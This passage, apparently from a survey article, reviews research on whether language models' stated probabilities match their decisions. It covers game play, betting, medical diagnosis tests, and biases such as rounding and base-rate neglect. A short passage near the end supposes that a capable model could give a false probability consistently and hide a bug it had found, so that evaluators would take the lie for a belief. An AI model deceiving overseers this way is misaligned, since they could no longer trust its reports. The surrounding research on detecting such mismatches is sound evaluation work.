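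To test whether the models could randomize as instructed, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told them to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/4, and the other letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, all six models chose the likelier letter in every or nearly every reply after reasoning. GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning made Qwen3.8 less accurate, increasing the average gap between its choice frequencies and the stated probabilities from 9.1 percentage points when it answered at once to 18.4 points.

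Giving the models a random number generator cut every model's average error from between 15 and 19 points to 3 points or less. In the game, some models left it unused. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when k was 2, but in 7% when k was 4 or 8, and it kept choosing Top. Haiku used it in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium play. Some models therefore chose the wrong strategy, in addition to having trouble randomizing.

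These failures are weaker evidence about scoring rules than they seem. A model that answers once, in a fresh context, can write "30%", but it cannot express a 30% chance by choosing one letter. GPT-4o failed in the same way when Jang and colleagues asked it for samples. Always choosing Top also doesn't lower Row's average payoff in a single game against a Column player who mixes correctly, because both of Row's actions then have the same average payoff. Row loses when an opponent can predict the choice.

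### Beliefs that the action doesn't follow

In repeated games, a model can have an estimate but fail to choose the action it favors. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play and asked for a single letter, with no reasoning.

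The researchers estimated what each model believed about the opponent by asking it directly and, separately, by training a probe to predict the opponent's true strategy from the model's activations just before it chose. The probe's estimates were closer to the truth than the stated ones. Always taking the best action given the probe's estimate would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95% of games.

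That percentage is less damning than it sounds. In a two-action game, a player who always takes the better action beats one who takes it only most of the time, so the figure mainly shows that the probe's estimate pointed to the better action in most games. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B closed 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play.

The probe may also overstate what the model had worked out. The opponent's strategy is close to the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose each action, and a similar predictor trained directly on the history of play estimated it almost as well as the probe did. The activations may hold little more than those shares. But Sobotka and colleagues found the same shortfall when they used the estimates the models stated in words, so it doesn't depend on the probe.

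The labels caused part of the shortfall. When the better action was called A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was called B, they gave it a much lower one. They preferred A even when the researchers changed the order of the actions. In the urn test, the experimenter should therefore vary both the labels and the order of the ticket pairs.

### Four explanations

A model might miss the best report because it makes arithmetic errors, follows a style it learned in training, writes reasoning that doesn't determine its final answer, or doesn't want the prize. These explanations predict different results on the urn with the unfamiliar rule, where the best report is 18% and the true chance is 30%.

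| Explanation | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips | Scattered errors on all three questions | Few errors on any question |
| Trained response style | Errors that lean one way, such as toward 50% | The same lean, with reasons given for it |
| Reasoning doesn't govern the answer | A report other than 18% | The same report, after a derivation that ends in 18% |
| No wish for the prize | A report of 30% | A report of 30%, after a derivation that ends in 18% |

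A model with no reason to pursue the prize can give the same answer as a model whose reasoning doesn't affect its answer. To separate the two cases, the experimenter can add an instruction to give the report with the best chance of winning. The first model can then follow the instruction and report 18%, while the second will still report something else.

When a model cannot reason first, slips probably explain much of its failure to give the optimal report. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.5's decisions on simple problems led to no losses at a medium reasoning setting, but to substantial losses on the same problems with reasoning switched off. Without reasoning, it chose the best action only 87 to 90% of the time even when the prompt supplied the probability.

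Models' poker play provides evidence of a trained style. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models wrote down their chance of winning a hand, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, a rule for comparing the two, and a decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and the price at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise when the chance exceeded the price by more than five points, but it only called, explaining that the hand had "marginal strength".

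Haiku broke its own rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and all but about one of these errors were on the cautious side. If the model had only been making mistakes in comparing two numbers, the errors would have gone both ways. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, such errors fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Some of the caution could also be good poker, since a sensible player might override so crude a rule. Caution can't be justified this way under a scoring rule, because the best report depends only on the urn and the payments.

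The poker data are evidence against a gap between a model's stated decision and its action. Haiku's action differed from its stated decision in 0.7% of cases. Wang's figure was 26%, but it came from a program that guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning, where a model often mentions several options before settling on one. Experimenters running the urn test should likewise ask for the derived report on a labeled line, because a program searching the reasoning might pick up a number the model had considered and dropped.

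It is harder to establish whether the reasoning governs the action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, usually hundreds of tokens before the model committed to it in writing. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning, so the earlier text did shape the choice.

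Okcu and colleagues also report that reasoning reduced the gap between the agent's beliefs and its actions from 0.467 to 0.268. The units come from an estimate of what the agent values, which the researchers inferred from its moves. Before reasoning, that estimate predicted the agent's moves only 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The 0.467 gap may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the agent's values more than a failure to act on its beliefs.

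The matching-pennies results weaken the claim that described prizes have no effect on models. Foster listed the earnings in the prompts without telling the models to maximize them, and the models still moved toward Top as its prize grew. Multiplying every prize by ten changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 points, so the models attended to which action paid more and hardly at all to how large the prizes were. A described penalty may change probability reports so little because a question about the chance of red has an answer that doesn't depend on payoffs, whereas a game offers little else to base a choice on.

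### Older and newer models

Newer models that reason before answering seem to have a much smaller gap between knowing the best answer and giving it on tasks with one calculable answer. At high reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-5.5's perfect record on the simple decision problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which was trained to reason, misapplied its own poker rule in 3.1% of decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku 4.5. However, only 62% of DeepSeek's replies contained a readable decision. Gemma 2 27B has no comparable results on these tasks, so comparing the newer models' results with its button presses means comparing different tests as well as different generations of model.

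A current reasoning model would probably pass all three questions about the urn under the ordinary rule. If it failed one, it would most likely be the menu, which has eleven options to compare. In the tests by Sobotka and colleagues, the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini when it had two actions and reopened when it had three. With the unfamiliar rule, the same model might derive 18% and pick the right tickets but report 30%. The experimenter would then need the added instruction to find out whether the model could not act on its derivation or had answered the question it was asked.

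## Checking reports against choices

In the urn test, the experimenter knows which report and which tickets are best because she filled the urn. For a question such as whether a patient has heart disease, she doesn't know the model's credence, but she can still check whether the model acts as someone with the reported credence would.

### The same check on people

Economists have long run this check on people. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) and Rey-Biel (2009) compared people's moves in games with the best replies to their stated beliefs. In the three-move games that Charness and colleagues survey, players chose the best reply 60% to 80% of the time. Suppose a player follows her stated belief in a share s of rounds and picks a move at random in the others. She then makes the best reply with probability s + (1 − s)/3. By this crude measure, players followed their stated beliefs in 40% to 70% of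 rounds.

A mismatch doesn't always mean that the report was false, because these comparisons assume that players want as much money as possible. A player who expects her partner to cooperate may cooperate in return out of kindness, even if defecting would earn her more. The experimenter would count her as acting against her belief, although she reported it honestly and took it into account.

### Tests without a known utility

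The objection is stronger for language models, since nobody knows what a model wants, if anything. Yamin and colleagues therefore ask whether any utility function at all could reconcile a model's reports with its actions. They also allow for choices that vary from run to run. Their agent has a credence p that a patient is ill, and an action a is worth

U_a = p·u(a, ill) + (1 − p)·u(a, healthy)

to it. The agent picks the probabilities λ_a with which it takes each action so as to maximize

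Σ λ_a·U_a − C(λ),

where C is any strictly convex function, which in effect is a cost of choosing some mixtures of actions over others. With one common choice of C, an agent with two actions takes the better one 73% of the time when their expected utilities differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Other choices of C describe agents that dislike ambiguity or that depart reluctantly from a default policy. The main restriction is that utility depends on the action and the patient's true condition, but not on the evidence. Otherwise a researcher could explain any behavior by saying that the agent likes diagnosing illness in patients with that particular set of symptoms.

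For such an agent, the evidence affects the action only through the credence. If the report equals the credence, then among patients with the same report, the action should carry no further information about who is ill. In symbols, with θ for the patient's true condition,

Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p).

The sufficiency test checks whether a model's decisions reflect information that its reported beliefs leave out. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses illness in 40. If its diagnoses reflect only the reported 30%, about 12 of those 40 patients should be ill. If 24 of them are ill, the model used information about these patients that it did not report. Predicting illness from the report alone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Using the diagnoses as well, one can predict 60% for the 40 diagnosed patients and 10% for the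 other 60, which lowers the error by 29%, to 0.15.

A model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the sufficiency test, so Yamin and colleagues add a monotonicity test. As the reported chance of illness rises, choices should shift steadily toward actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. Let d_a be u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy), and let q_a(p) be the probability of taking action a after a report of p. Then

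M(p) = Σ q_a(p)·d_a

should never fall as p rises. With two actions, this just means that the model diagnoses illness more often when it reports a higher chance of it.

The formula is needed because the models could also defer instead of making a diagnosis. Suppose d is 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for "ill". If a model chooses "healthy" for 80% of patients with low reports and defers on the other 20%, M, the average of d, is 0.1. If it chooses "healthy" for 30% of patients with middling reports, defers on 40% and chooses "ill" for 30%, M is 0.5. The researchers don't know the values of d, so they sort the reports into five groups and search for the values that make the smallest rise in M between neighboring groups, called the margin, as large as possible. If even the largest margin is negative, no utility function makes M rise throughout. M can rise by at most 1 over the four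 steps between groups, so the margin can't exceed 0.25. The exception is when two neighboring groups have identical choices and the test skips the step between them.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some agent of this kind, with the reported probabilities as its credences, would produce exactly the same reports and actions, so no further test on such data could rule out an agent of this kind. The proof needs a slightly weaker condition on C.

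But both tests ignore the scale of the reports. A model that always reports half its credence, saying 10% when its credence is 20%, would pass both. Anyone who knows the report can work out the credence, so the action adds no information. The patients also stay in the same order, so choices still rise with the report. A risk-averse person who shades her reports under the quadratic scoring rule would pass too, as long as different credences still led to different reports. The tests can catch a distortion only if it changes the order of the reports or loses information, as when a respondent reports one half for every credence between one third and two thirds.

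### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four diagnoses. They took records of structural heart disease from a New York medical center and records of diabetes from a US telephone survey. For fever and colic in children, they drew cases from probability models built by an expert in pediatric medicine. They described the evidence in sentences, for instance saying that a patient was male, between 50 and 69, and had an abnormal heart tracing, and asked the language model for a probability. In a separate context, they asked whether it could decide, and what it would decide if it had to. They used 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

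In the table, the gain from knowing the action is the average reduction in squared error when a prediction of the patient's condition uses both the action and the report instead of the report alone. The margin is the average over the four tasks.

| Model | Gain from knowing the action | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
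| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

A statistical test of sufficiency failed for all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the reports did not help. Knowing the action reliably improved predictions in eight combinations but made them slightly worse for DeepSeek on colic. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the violations are small for the strongest models, which is fair on average but not for every task. On heart disease, the gain in prediction was 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22.4% for DeepSeek.

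The models did better on monotonicity. The margin was clearly positive in nine combinations and indistinguishable from zero in six. Only Llama's choices on fever violated the condition, with a margin of −0.011. Results were weakest on diabetes, where the margin averaged 0.010. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a margin of zero there, and knowing its action did not improve the predictions. It may have made nearly the same decision for every patient, which would pass the sufficiency test without showing that its reports guided its decisions.

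Some of the sufficiency violations may come from noise in the reports rather than from information the models left out. Each model's answers to a repeated question varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model usually reports 20% for one patient and 40% for another, but on one run reports 30% for both. Its decisions, made in other runs, will still tend to differ, and so will the patients' true chances of being ill. The action then adds information to the 30% reports, even though the model's usual report leaves nothing out. Comparing single reports with averages over many runs would show how much of the violation comes from noise.

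A model whose reports match its actions can still give reports that are inconsistent with each other. If a model gives a patient a 50% chance of testing positive, and a 30% chance of disease if the test is positive and 10% if it is negative, then before the result is known it should report the average, a 20% chance of disease. Yamin and colleagues found that the language models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

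### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a single hidden number, z, and treat each answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy measure of it. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average answer.

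Three of the questions asked for a probability, one as a number, one as a choice of five ranges, and one in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other twelve gave a rule based on one of four thresholds, each described in three ways.

The statistical model assumes that the stated number averages z. For decisions, it assumes that

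log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z,

with β above zero and a separate α and β for each question. The decision is a coin flip when the log odds of z equal −α/β, which gives a threshold. If β is 3 and the threshold is 20%, the model acts 83% of the time when z is 30% and 8% of the time when z is 10%.

Smolin and Wilder kept a fifth of the cases for testing and used others to estimate α and β for each question. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and less capable ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or more flexible curves barely changed the results.

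In a harder test, the statistical model had to predict decisions in a domain, or under a way of describing the decision, that was not in the data used to fit it. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable language models, explaining roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in decisions, but became much worse for weaker ones. The comparison may make the weaker models look better than they are, because it left out cases in which any of the 16 answers was unreadable. Only 63% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases remained.

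For the best models, the single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder measured this power as concordance above 0.5. If all the answers together scored 0.95, for example, a stated probability alone would score about 0.91. An experimenter therefore loses little by asking a strong model for one number. With a weak model, one number summarizes the answers much less well, and the other answers depend less on any common belief.

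They also repeated a version of the sufficiency test. Their measure is the average size of the covariance between decision and outcome among cases with the same z, divided by the frequency of the outcome. The imaginary clinic with 40 diagnoses would score 40%. Highly capable models scored below 5% on average. This test is easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues' test, because z was inferred from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested.

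### A cutoff, a cost and a bet

The twelve decisions with a stated rule show the scale of the reports, which the tests of Yamin and colleagues do not take into account. In one prompt, the rule might be to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. In another, missing a sick patient might be four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third might offer a bet that gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. All three set the same 20% threshold for anyone who maximizes the average payoff.

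Since z is on the same scale as the stated probabilities, we can compare the fitted threshold with the one in the prompt. If the model that reports half its credence followed the rules using its full credence, it would start screening patients when it reported 10%, and its fitted thresholds would be half the instructed ones in every framing.

Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values, and its thresholds depended little on the framing. The thresholds of the weaker Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further from those values and changed with the framing, even though the best decision stayed the same. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent rule, which Smolin and Wilder note could be justified by risk aversion.

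Even weak models' decisions usually moved in the right direction as z rose. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that these models have degrees of belief, but not in the form of probabilities. A model might correctly rank two patients by how likely they are to be ill without being able to apply a 20% cutoff. For such a model, "20%" is a place in a ranking, so multiplying it by the cost of an illness would give a meaningless figure.

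### The model or the conversation as respondent

Smolin and Wilder sampled several reports from each piece of a model's reasoning and found that about half of the variation in the reports within a case came from differences in the reasoning. The reasoning prompt didn't ask for a number, so the later reports didn't have to repeat one.

For each case, they then asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers given after the same piece of reasoning predicted each other better than answers given after different pieces did, sometimes by a wide margin, though answers given after different pieces still had some predictive value. The model has general tendencies that carry over between conversations, but it forms a separate belief in each one.

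Whether a researcher should question a single conversation or the model across many conversations depends on her purpose. A doctor who wants to know why an assistant recommended a test should ask for its probability in the same conversation, because a new conversation might produce a different one. A developer comparing two models should average reports over many fresh pieces of reasoning. If reports on a case have a standard deviation of 10 points, and half of the variance comes from the reasoning, the average of 25 reports from one piece of reasoning has a standard error of about 7 points. Taking five reports from each of five pieces reduces it to about 3.5 points.

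This also affects how to read the sufficiency violations. Yamin and colleagues asked for beliefs and decisions in separate contexts, so they treated the model, rather than a single conversation, as the respondent. Beliefs and decisions from the same conversation could match more closely than those they collected.

### Bets on the wrong side

The most direct evidence of a mismatch between reports and choices comes from Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether one of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured belief by asking for a probability and by reading the model's token probabilities for a one-letter answer, T or F. They then showed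 the model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs, with limited capital and a stated utility function.

The best bet depends on the gap between credence and price. Someone with a credence of 0.7 should buy at a price of 0.5. With linear utility she should stake all her capital, and with logarithmic utility a fraction (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 40%. Most models could work out such bets for a fair coin. On the real questions, no model bet on the side its belief favored more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best ones than not betting would have been.

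The market price is also evidence, so a sensible model might update its credence after seeing it. Suppose its credence is 60% and falls to 35% when it sees a price of 20%. It should then bet less than it would have at 60%, but still on the same side. Learning from the price could therefore explain why the size of a bet doesn't match the reported credence, but it would not normally explain a bet on the wrong side.

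The one-letter measure could produce false mismatches. A model with a credence of 70% might give the letter T a probability of 95%, because it has to answer with one letter and T is more likely to be correct. If the price is 80%, the model would be sensible to bet against the event, but that bet would count as inconsistent with the 95%. This can't explain all the mismatches, because Pal and colleagues also found them with stated probabilities.

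A model that bets on the wrong side more than half the time does worse than chance, which suggests a systematic error. It may be betting on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one. For example, if its credence in an event is 30% and the price is 20%, betting on the event is good value, but a model that considers only that the event is unlikely will bet against it. The models bet the same way under the two utility functions about 85 to 90% of the time, so they followed some consistent policy. Offering the same question at several prices would show whether a model responds to the price at all.

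Pal and colleagues also tested a choice that didn't involve money. They told a model that its answer to a question was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the rate of keeping answers always rises with confidence, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The Llama model's score depended heavily on how the researchers measured its confidence. It averaged 0.04 with token probabilities and 0.59 with the spread of repeated answers.

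### Stated answers and next-token probabilities

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) also concerns measurement. It compares two kinds of output from about a dozen open-weight models. To get a "stated answer", the researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, such as the probability that a fair die lands on 2. To get a "revealed belief", they gave it a text about someone rolling a fair die that stopped just before the number it landed on, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each number as the next token.

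The larger models almost always chose the right stated answer for a single die, but their next-token probabilities favored the first face. Before instruction tuning, the models' largest error on any face averaged between 6 and 17 percentage points for a single roll, and rose to between 13 and 41 points when the text mentioned an earlier, unrelated roll. Instruction tuning did not improve these probabilities. The probabilities were sometimes more accurate than the stated answers, though. When the text revealed that the roll was even, the next-token probabilities mostly ruled out odd faces, while many models got the multiple-choice question wrong.

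The next-token distribution, which Mondal and colleagues treat as the model's exact belief, is a prediction about text. Someone who writes an example about a die has to name a face, and writers may well favor some faces. A model that has learned this could favor 1 as the next token and still act as though the die were fair. The study didn't test this, because the models made no decisions. An experimenter could offer each model a choice between £10 if a fair die lands on 1 and a lottery with a 25% chance of £10. A model that acts on its stated probability of one in six would take the lottery, and one that acts on a next-token probability of 30% would take the bet on the die.

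### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from model strength. The most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study are newer than any Pal and colleagues tested, and its weak models also gave poor results. Yamin and colleagues also found the largest sufficiency violations in Llama. But model strength doesn't explain all of the disagreement. In the betting experiment, the GPT models did badly, and better-calibrated models sometimes bet against their beliefs more often.

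The prompts also differed in whether they left room for reasoning. Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before every answer, so a model could estimate a probability and apply the stated rule to it. Pal and colleagues took one of their two measures of belief from a single letter, and Mondal and colleagues read the probabilities of the next token, so neither measure let the model reason first. Reasoning is a legitimate way to reach a decision, but good results with it are weak evidence of how an agent will do when it has to act at once.

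The tests also have different requirements, so a model can pass one and fail another. Suppose a model accepts a bet only when its stated probability is at least 15 points above the break-even point. It ranks the cases correctly and its choices rise with its reports, so it passes the monotonicity test, and Smolin and Wilder's main analysis fits a higher threshold. In a prediction market, the same model would refuse or misjudge bets whenever its belief and the price were close. A measure of how often it takes the side its stated probability favors would therefore record many failures.

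To find out which difference matters most, a researcher could give the strongest current models the betting task and change one feature at a time. She could draw the prices at random and tell the model so, so that the prices carry no evidence, have the model reason before stating its belief, or ask for the belief and the bet in both orders. If the mismatches between beliefs and bets disappeared when prices were random, the models had been learning from the market or following it. If they persisted, the models were making the wrong bets for their stated beliefs.

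### A consistent false report

Passing all these tests doesn't show that a model holds the credence it reports. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it. A pass applies only to cases like those tested, and the tests so far use single decisions about events that either happen or don't. An agent that gathers evidence over many steps may behave differently. Bets also can't separate a respondent's credence from how much it values winning in each outcome, so a model that values winning more in one outcome than in another could pass with a false report.

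Deliberate deception is a harder problem because a capable model could report a false probability and make every decision in the test as though it were true. Smolin and Wilder point out that evaluations of lying assume a model has beliefs that evaluators can elicit, since a lie contradicts what the speaker believes. If evaluators infer those beliefs from the model's reports and choices, they will mistake a consistent lie for a belief. A model that reported a 2% chance of a bug and always recommended running the program would look sincere, even if it had found the bug.

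## Human reporting biases in model answers

A report can be wrong without any attempt to deceive. People asked for a probability often give a convenient number, and language models learned to answer from text that people wrote. A model that answers 50% may have a credence of one half, or it may be giving the answer people usually give when unsure.

### What people do to their reports

People cluster their answers on convenient numbers, especially 50%. Offerman and colleagues' participants gave that answer about three times as often as they would have if they had reported honestly. People also shift their reports toward the center, as the Pittsburgh students did when they saw the payoffs of the binarized scoring rule.

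People also neglect base rates, the frequencies of things before any particular evidence comes in. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to read character sketches and judge how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group read that the sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other read that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Their average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If a sketch moves the odds of being an engineer from 3:7 to even, its likelihood ratio is 7/3, so it should move odds of 7:3 to 49:9, a probability of 84%.

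Finally, people often give inconsistent probabilities for related events. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a study in which 58.5% of human judgments rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. The figure for GPT-5 was 18.8%.

### Round numbers

Heaping is the easiest of these biases to find in models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common number was 95, which it reported 42% of the time.

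The models' reports clustered near the top of the scale, whereas those of the people in Offerman's experiment clustered in the middle. The questions may explain the difference, because the models answered between 68% and 81% of them correctly and so had little reason to report 50. The experiment with models shows a strong preference for round numbers, but it doesn't show whether models report 50 when they know nothing about the answer.

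### Base rates and new evidence

Jhang wrote new problems that state a base rate and a test's accuracy. If a test catches 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of non-cases, the probability that a positive result is a true case is 8%, 50% or 79% when the base rate is 1%, 10% or 30%. All the models tested, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-6.1 Sol, came close to the right answers when the numbers were stated plainly.

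Results were much worse when the numbers appeared in a story and the models answered without reasoning. Qwen3-8B missed by 30 percentage points on average and GPT-4o mini by 11, though each figure comes from only four problems. Some of these errors may come from copying numbers rather than ignoring base rates. A model that copies the test's 90% from the story gives the same answer as a person who ignores how rare the disease is, so Jhang also counted how often answers repeated a number from the prompt.

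Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* found that, in poker, Llama 3.1 70B gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its changes in estimates were three to six times too large and barely tracked the strength of the evidence.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that models without instruction tuning gave to phrases before and after a piece of evidence, and compared the change in the odds with the likelihood ratio implied by each model's own probabilities. Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but every model updated too little. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the slope of the observed change in log odds against the expected change was 0.46, so evidence that should have doubled the odds multiplied them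 by about 1.4. These are probabilities of text, which may differ from credences, and Imran and colleagues think the small updates may be related to how improbable their evidence sentences were.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, while modern reasoning models computed the exact answer when a formula existed. When they could run code, the reasoning models also came close to the right answer on problems without a formula.

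Violating Bayes' rule isn't always a mistake worth correcting. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian belief updates, and others looked like a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results on later tasks than an exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so applying Bayes' rule to it carries the errors forward.

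### Probabilities that don't add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They asked for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "rainy or cold", then checked sums that always equal zero for a coherent respondent, such as the chance of rain, plus the chance of cold without rain, minus the chance of rain or cold.

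The models' sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were near zero, and those with more added terms were above zero. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

The best models have improved since then. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven models related questions in separate contexts. In one kind of problem, a model saw a news source's track record and estimated the chance that a claim was true, the chance that the source was careful, the chance that the claim was true if the source was careful, and the chance that it was true if the source was careless. The last three estimates imply a value for the first. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the implied value by 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

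Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3's mismatches between direct answers and implied values mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had mismatches that persisted, with a typical size of 0.27 to 0.35 in log odds, or about 7 to 9 percentage points near a probability of one half. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than the implied values, while Gemini's tended to be lower, so the models don't share a single bias inherited from human text.

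### Belief questions and preference questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger models gave more human answers to questions about preferences but not to questions about beliefs. They gave twelve models from 2023 and 2024 sixteen questions that psychologists had used to document human biases, and collected 100 answers to each. If imitation explained everything, larger models should give more human answers to every kind of question, because they predict human text better.

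Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the newer but smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. On the six preference questions, which covered topics such as gains and losses, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power helped models find the statistically correct answer. Another explanation is that belief questions have a correct answer, and the papers and textbooks that describe the human mistake usually give the correction. A larger model could have learned that correction better. Its answer would then also be copied, but from those texts rather than from the experiment's participants.

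### Noise or imitation

Zhu and Griffiths explain the human-like pattern by supposing that the model has a coherent credence but reports it imperfectly. Random error that averages zero wouldn't bias the average report, so they borrow a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. A respondent with credence p imagines N cases and counts those in which the event occurs. Because N is small, she combines the count with a prior that favors neither outcome, whose strength is β. Her average report is

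r = [N/(N + 2β)] × p + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 10 and β = 1, a credence of p becomes a report of 5p/6 + 1/12. A credence of 0.9 is therefore reported as 0.83 and a credence of 0.1 as 0.17, which accounts for the pull toward the center.

It also makes the probabilities inconsistent. Suppose her credences are 0.4 for rain, 0.3 for cold without rain and 0.7 for rain or cold. Her average reports are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.67, so the first two add up to 0.75, more than the 0.67 she reports for rain or cold. This happens because each average report is five-sixths of her credence plus 1/12, and adding the first two counts the 1/12 twice.

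An older theory, in which people misread some of the imagined cases, predicts the same average estimates. If a person misreads each case with probability 1/12, the expected share she counts is again 5p/6 + 1/12. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler but acknowledge that their data don't distinguish the two theories.

On the other reading, the model reproduces what people write when asked such questions. The estimates in its training text were already rounded and pulled toward the center, so a model that copied them would show the same inconsistencies without sampling from any credence. It could also show the other regularity Zhu and Griffiths found, that repeated answers vary most when they average near one half. Even a respondent who answered 0.5 to everything would produce an exaggerated version of the human pattern of sums. The pattern alone is therefore poor evidence for either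 reading.

### Moving the scale

Changing the response scale distinguishes a habit of writing particular numbers from a tendency to answer near the middle of the probability range. On a scale from 0 to 73, a model with a credence of one half should answer 36 or 37. A model that has learned to write "50" when unsure will still write 50, which now means 68%. The test would need questions on which the model has no information, such as which of two invented villages will get more rain.

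Dai and Wang used this scale to ask models how confident they were in their own answers. Multiples of five made up 94% of GPT-5.2's reports on the ordinary scale, 77% on the scale from 0 to 73, and 58% on a scale from 3 to 38. Only about one in five numbers on each scale is a multiple of five, so the model still favored them on the unusual scales. Some models also gave numbers outside the scale. On the narrowest scale, 21% of Qwen3-30B's answers were clearly out of range.

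A rounded answer can still report a credence, because rounding loses little information. On the scale from 0 to 73, rounding to the nearest multiple of five moves a whole number by at most two, or less than three percentage points. On the ordinary scale, the rounded reports were still mostly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An answer outside the allowed range is better evidence of habit than rounding is, since no credence corresponds to it.

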